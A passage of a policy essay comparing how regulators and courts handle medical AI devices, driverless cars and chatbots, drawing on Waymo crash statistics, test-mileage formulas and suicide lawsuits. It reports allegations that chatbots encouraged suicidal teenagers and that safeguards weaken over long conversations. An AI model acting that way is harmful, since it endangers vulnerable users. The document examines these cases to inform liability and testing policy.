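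In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA would judge risk by how far a function directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Software that gives general information about a drug would rank as lower risk than software that changes a patient's dose. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA also proposes testing the devices' competence somewhat as medical boards test doctors, with benchmarks first and then checks in clinical settings. The proposal responds to the difficulty that generative AI can receive and produce far too many different texts for anyone to test them all.

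These ideas are not yet policy, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's approach to risk but wants the agency to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. If the Chamber's view prevails, competence tests would not apply to the chatbots that most people use.

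### An "FDA for AI"

Some people want the government to license frontier models in much the same way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. Licensing is attractive because a company would have to produce evidence before release, and a regulator could refuse permission. Regulators could also use change control plans to handle frequent updates. A developer and a regulator could agree on the tests and pass marks before training, so the developer could not relax them after a bad result.

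But the FDA's task is easier than testing a general-purpose model in two ways. Rapid VO has one fixed purpose, to flag blockages in certain arteries on one kind of scan in adults. Specialists can also look at each scan and decide whether the software was right. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and evaluators can't determine from its answers whether it would have helped someone carry out an attack. They have to rely on proxy tasks instead, and may disagree about what a good score means.

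Comparison with an earlier product also works badly for frontier models. A stroke detector that performs at least as well as its predecessor is probably at least as safe, but a general model that performs better than its predecessor may be more dangerous, because it may also be better at helping with a weapon. The 510(k) route, which handles 96% of AI device authorisations, would therefore have no good equivalent for frontier models. Each major model might need something closer to premarket approval, which has a median review time of almost a year, and many frontier models are superseded sooner than that.

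The FDA does not propose to license general models. Under its discussion paper, a device maker that builds on another company's model would still have to prove that the finished device is safe, according to Covington. The model's developer could give the FDA confidential information about the model, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise the model for use in any device. This suggests that a licence is easier to justify for a defined use or danger than for a model as a whole. It isn't evidence against all licensing of frontier models, since the FDA is responsible for medical products, not for preventing mass-casualty attacks.

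A regulator could license a therapy chatbot for adults with mild depression and require a minimum rate of safe responses when a user mentions suicide. It could also block the release of a model that helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task more often than a stated limit. Neither decision would show that the model was safe in other respects.

Both kinds of licence would need government scientists who can find the flaws in a company's tests. According to the Reuters investigation, the FDA's main unit for assessing medical AI had about 40 people in early 2025, but about 15 of them then left or lost their jobs in federal cuts. Two former employees said some device reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices and is still recruiting.

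## Driverless cars: measuring a risk of death

No US federal agency has to approve how a driverless car drives before it goes on the road. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. Some states require permits, but regulators still learn much of what they know about driverless cars from crashes.

### Two crashes and their legal results

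On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and relied on a safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

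Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the safety driver, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Only the driver was convicted, although the NTSB had also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. She survived with serious injuries.

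California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it video of the collision but not of the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials what it showed. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

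The original collision was mostly another driver's fault, and Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the dragging immediately. California could punish Cruise quickly because it needed the state's permission to operate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. Neither crash shows how often driverless cars kill people compared with human drivers.

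### How many miles would be enough?

In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If the cars kill nobody during the test, the distance is:

miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / death rate

A dangerous car can have a clean record by luck. If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that a car is less deadly than human drivers, the test must be long enough that a car as deadly as they are would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a death. That chance is 5% when *rm* is 2.996. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the test would have to cover about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles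 per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Even one death during the test makes the required distance much longer. For the same death rate and confidence level, it rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

Driverless cars will be involved in some deaths even if they are safer than human drivers. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 275 million miles, they would average 2.4 deaths, compared with three for human drivers, and these are too few deaths to tell the two rates apart. Over 11 billion miles, the averages would be about 99 and 124. Chance would typically move the driverless count by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 would usually be noticeable.

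Kalra and Paddock's general formula for this kind of test can be written as:

miles = (1 − *A*) × *z*² / (*A*² × *r*)

Here *A* is the improvement over human drivers as a fraction, *r* is the human death rate and *z* depends on how sure the tester wants to be. With *z* at 1.645, the tester has 95% confidence but only a 50% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement, and needs about 5 billion miles. Raising *z* to 2.487 increases the chance of detection to 80% and the distance required to just over 11 billion miles. Because *A* is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, with a 5% improvement requiring 215 billion.

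Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a driverless car injures people no more often than human drivers do, and that 161 million miles would usually be enough to detect an injury rate 20% lower than human drivers'.

They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would also need simulations, tests of particular situations and limited pilot services. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the hard choice this leaves for regulators. Cars that go on the road early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

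### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven enough miles to make some of these comparisons. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
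| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies that Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but can't adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the roughly 32% that people never report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. The comparison for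 crashes in which an airbag deploys has no such correction and still shows a reduction of 82%.

Waymo's total mileage is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock assumed no deaths and used a national death rate that covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

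At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an SUV ran into stopped traffic at high speed. An empty Waymo was waiting there at a red light. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes this as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.
- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and fell into the path of another car. Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, says the Waymo was signalling and giving way to a pedestrian.
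- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) attributes a similar account to the police.

In each case, the driver of another vehicle caused the first impact. That is reassuring about Waymo's driving, although the accounts of the first two crashes come largely from the company.

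Waymo has also tried to estimate its effect on deaths by simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a simulation of past human crashes can't reveal new kinds of failure, such as pulling over with a pedestrian under the car.

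### Objections to the company's analysis

Waymo's own results may be biased, because the company chose the methods and has a financial interest in the answer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the companies' crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. By city, Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on the researchers' judgement in sorting crashes, but its injury result is almost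 the same as Waymo's.

Robotaxis often travel empty, which probably explains some of the difference in injuries, because there are fewer people in them to hurt. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found no passengers in 45% of Waymo's reported crashes. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and injuries to pedestrians also fell by 93%.

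Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) argues that Waymo has not made cities safer, because traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. It calls this a 2.6% increase, but those numbers give 0.4%. City totals are also a poor test of Waymo's driving. In the IIHS study, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the areas and years in which Waymo covered 50 million, so even perfect driving by Waymo would have made no visible difference to the total.

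A more serious gap is that Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it leaves out crashes that a Waymo causes without touching anything. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Human crash records have the same limitation, but stopping in bad places may be a particular weakness of driverless cars. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that most of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Other drivers seem to have caused most of the crashes, including 48 in which a vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

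Overall, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong. It doesn't cover other companies' cars or freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven too few miles on them.

### The rules in the United States, the UK and the UN

The legal systems differ mainly in whether a company must prove safety in advance and in whom they compare the car with.

| Rules | Permission before use | Safety standard | Status in December 2026 |
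| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal | No approval of the driving itself | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | Crash reporting since 2021, amended in June 2025 |
| California | State permits for testing and public use | No unreasonable risk to the public | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorisation | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Passed, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
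| UN Regulation 157 | Approval of each vehicle type by a national authority | No collision that a competent and careful driver could prevent | In force since 2021 for automated lane keeping |

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the main US federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. At first this included even trivial contact. An amendment in June 2025 brought the threshold closer to the one for human drivers, who generally report only crashes that cause injury or more than about $1,000 in damage.

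Companies do not have to report how many miles their driverless cars travel, so researchers can count crashes but often can't calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could calculate one only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They also had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then read the descriptions one by one, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Requiring companies to report monthly mileage by city and type of road would fix much of the problem.

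NHTSA designed the reports mainly to find defects. If it finds one that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, which for a driverless car may require only a software update. Companies usually start recalls themselves. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

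The UK's Automated Vehicles Act sets a stricter standard. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, and a more serious offence applies if someone dies or is badly injured. Cruise's conduct in 2023 is close to what this rule is meant to prevent. The government said in 2025 that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026, before the full system starts.

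Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. Waymo has the same problem comparing its cars with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows why the choice of standard matters. A Waymo hit a child near a school during drop-off time, and Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a human could have. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

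The UN regulation makes the standard more precise by describing an imaginary driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then decelerates at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, this driver's car travels about 19 metres before braking begins. If the imaginary driver would avoid the crash, the automated car must avoid it too. A laboratory can test this without waiting for deaths on the road. Certifying cars by an agreed failure rate is attractive for the same reason. But the model covers only a few situations in ordinary motorway traffic, and would be little help in judging how a car should respond to a child near a school.

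Regulation 157 began with lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Countries that apply it can accept one another's approvals, but the United States is not one of them. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft of a wider regulation on automated driving, including driverless taxis. It would require a company to present a structured argument that its car is safe, pass an audit of its safety management and monitor its cars in use. The UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on it in June 2026, and the rules would apply from 2027 at the earliest.

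### California's freeway restriction

A regulator can act on dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents that led to the decision. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction incident involved no collisions or injuries.

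California's freeway restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It does not affect city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year.

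The decision is compatible with Waymo having 82% fewer injury crashes, because that figure excludes freeways and an average can hide a particular danger. A car that drives into a construction zone at freeway speed could kill several people working there on foot. The DMV had also seen the same mistake repeatedly, even after earlier corrective measures. If Waymo's software misreads a road closure, thousands of cars may share the fault, whereas one person's mistake does not make other drivers more likely to repeat it.

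Human drivers also enter closed roads, but the published reasons for the ban include no comparison of how often they and Waymos do so. If Waymos are otherwise safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban could cause some injuries by moving passengers into ordinary cars. Nobody has enough freeway data to know whether they are safer. The DMV could make it easier to judge whether Waymo had fixed the problem by publishing a test for lifting the ban, such as a set number of closures that the cars must recognise without a mistake.

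### When a human is still supposed to be driving

Most cars with automated features still need an attentive driver. Tesla's Autopilot could steer, brake and keep its distance from other cars, but the driver had to supervise it and take over when necessary. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned who should pay when both the driver and the system fail.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

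Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but Tesla could still appeal.

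The verdict shows that a carmaker may be liable despite a driver's obvious mistake if the company could have foreseen that mistake. It doesn't make carmakers liable whenever a driver misuses an assistance system, since another jury could weigh similar facts differently. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Such recommendations aren't binding, but a plaintiff can use one to argue that the company knew about the danger and could have reduced it.

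## Chatbots and suicide: lawsuits and duties of care

No US court appears to have held a trial on whether a chatbot caused someone's suicide. Of the two best-known cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended in a settlement and *Raine v. OpenAI* has not reached trial. Most of what the public knows about these deaths is therefore still allegation.

### The two cases

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots, many of them modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot, that it had used sexual language with him and asked whether he had a plan for suicide, and that the maker had recklessly released the app to teenagers.

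In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October with $50 million to $100 million in assets. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits and puts the people suing among the company's other creditors, so families who have not settled may recover little. The company had already added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

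Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicide. Their law firm, Edelson, contends that just before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

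OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed "misuse". Its terms bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025).

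In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case against OpenAI with 11 others, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a single judge could take charge (*Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen such lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused any of the deaths.

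### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict liability, a company must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the company was careful. This rule generally covers goods, not services or ideas. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Character.AI's maker argued its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, but Conway rejected the argument. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) notes that under the ruling, the app counts as a product only where the alleged defect lies in its design, not in the ideas it expresses.

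The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. Releasing an app without an age check is clearly a design choice, while a single cruel sentence is closer to expression. Sycophancy is somewhere in between, because it results from training but appears only in what the chatbot writes.

Google is contesting the same question in a case about Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide after using its Gemini chatbot. Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Conway's ruling does not bind the court in the Gavalas case.

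### Is its output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both government censorship and lawsuits over speech. In 1988 a California appeals court used it to reject a suit by the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The company behind Character.AI made a similar argument and also cited the public's right to receive speech.

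Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, Daily Journal reports. This left open a question that the company could have raised again later. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but Conway did not allow one. The settlement ended any chance of an appeal ruling in that case.

The comparison with music seems weak because a song is the same for every listener and its writer doesn't know them, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just said that they want to die. But a ruling that chatbot output is never speech would be too broad, because it could let a government punish a company for chatbot output that criticises officials.

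OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. The law fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own replies. According to the Daily Journal, the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases.

### What counts as a defect?

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it does not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that ChatGPT is defective in this way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a jury weighs the risks of the design against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

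In their request to group the OpenAI cases, filed with the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs allege defects including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, sycophancy and constant availability. Most of these features also help people, so a jury using the second test would need evidence about each one. An expert could, for example, run the same simulated conversations with the memory on and off, and compare how often the chatbot encouraged suicide. Constant availability would be hard to call a defect, since crisis lines offer it too.

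The plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. To succeed on this claim, they need to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger and that a warning would have made a difference.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation between another person's carelessness and the death. California allows exceptions, for example when the defendant's conduct caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to commit suicide. The plaintiff must also show that the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it is not a substantial factor if the person would have died without it.

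Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what the person wrote and how the chatbot replied, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it, because a chatbot could make an existing danger worse. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental health problems. If that is correct, OpenAI will find it harder to attribute his death to an earlier illness.

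The number of users who have died by suicide is weak evidence that chatbots cause suicide. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. To measure any effect, researchers would have to compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who are not heavy users, and allow for the possibility that people in distress use chatbots more.

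A company can also argue that it had no duty to prevent the death. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT with the pastors, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide, which is worse than failing to refer someone for help.

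State attorneys general may be able to avoid the problem of causation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public, without good grounds, that its products were safe. A state can generally win such a case by proving deception, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death.

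### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets duties for companies that offer "companion chatbots". A company must:

- maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human
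- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027, on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made

Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This could simplify part of a family's case, because they could point to a specific duty the company broke. They would still have to show that the violation caused the injury.

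The law does not set how often a chatbot must recognise a suicidal user, and the annual reports will not show how often chatbots do so. If a company reports 100,000 referrals, that could be nearly all of its users in crisis or a tenth of them. A count of referrals also leaves out what the chatbot wrote next. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and his parents allege that it encouraged his suicide in the same months.

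### Later state laws and federal proposals

In September 2026 California added SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. An audit could supply the evidence that SB 243's reports lack if it measures how chatbots respond to children in crisis, not just whether the company has a written policy. Washington and Oregon also passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027.

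Two bills in Congress would regulate chatbots differently. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the first question in *Garcia* nationwide. Neither bill appears to have become law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) says that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies, among other things, to evaluate their chatbots and publish the results.

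### Which chatbots count as companions?

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. A few words in the definition of a companion chatbot, for example, can create such an exemption.

SB 243 covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably covers ChatGPT and Gemini, although most people use them for other things. The law excludes customer service bots, video game characters that cannot discuss self-harm, and simple voice assistants.

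New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems "designed to" simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The maker of a general assistant can more easily argue that it designed the product for something else. A law that covered only products marketed as companions would exclude general assistants.

That would be a serious gap, because ChatGPT and Gemini are both general assistants. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that Gavalas first used Gemini for ordinary purposes such as help with writing. The companies reasonably argue that some duties make little sense for a general assistant, such as telling a student to take a break from an essay. Legislators could apply crisis protocols to every chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with the public, and keep the other duties for companion apps. The US Food and Drug Administration's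 rules do not fill the gap, since they mainly cover chatbots sold as treatment.

### How chatbots respond in tests

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

Researchers led by Ryan McBain at RAND tested how chatbots respond to isolated questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, had 13 clinicians rate how risky each would be to answer, and put each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions the clinicians rated very high risk. For questions rated between very low and very high risk, whether a chatbot answered had little relation to the clinicians' ratings.

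A short test can miss much of the danger. If each reply to a suicidal user has a 1% chance of being harmful, and replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply over 100 replies is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The real figure could be higher, because replies are not independent. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations, so ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first and much later give an answer that it should not.

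OpenAI has since published results from its own tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On a separate set of long conversations, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the desired behaviour. It also deliberately picked hard cases, so the 9% failure rate does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

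VERA-MH, an open-source test developed by the mental health company Spring Health, lets outsiders run their own checks on chatbots. One AI model plays users with different levels of suicide risk over a whole conversation with the chatbot, and another grades the chatbot's replies using a scoring guide written by clinicians. In a validation study, the clinicians' ratings agreed with one another at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the AI grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81. This suggests the grading is fairly sound, but simulated users may not write like people in crisis.

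Newer products still fail some tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an October 2026 review in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

### Could a test become the standard of care?

A jury could already use any of these results as evidence for or against a company. But a good result would not automatically protect the company, because US courts can find that a whole industry's usual practice is careless.

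None of the tests is ready to be the legal standard by itself. Nobody has shown that chatbots with better scores have fewer suicides among their users. Clinicians also disagree about which replies are acceptable, and in OpenAI's work they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A crude test could even do harm, because a chatbot might score well by giving a hotline number and ending every conversation about suicide, which could drive people away from help.

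A more limited standard seems feasible. A legislature or regulator could require simulated conversations of at least 100 turns and count only failures that clinicians clearly agree on, such as encouraging suicide or giving information about methods. If a chatbot completed 300 such conversations without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate in conversations of that kind was below about 1%. An independent tester would have to keep the conversations secret, so that companies could not train their chatbots to pass, and repeat the test after each major update.

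### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a family in the EU will not have to argue that point as Garcia did. It covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, and a company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use.

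The family must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but the directive makes both easier. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and chat logs. The court must then presume some things unless the company disproves them:

- **Defect:** if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
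- **Causation:** if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from that defect.
- **Either or both:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

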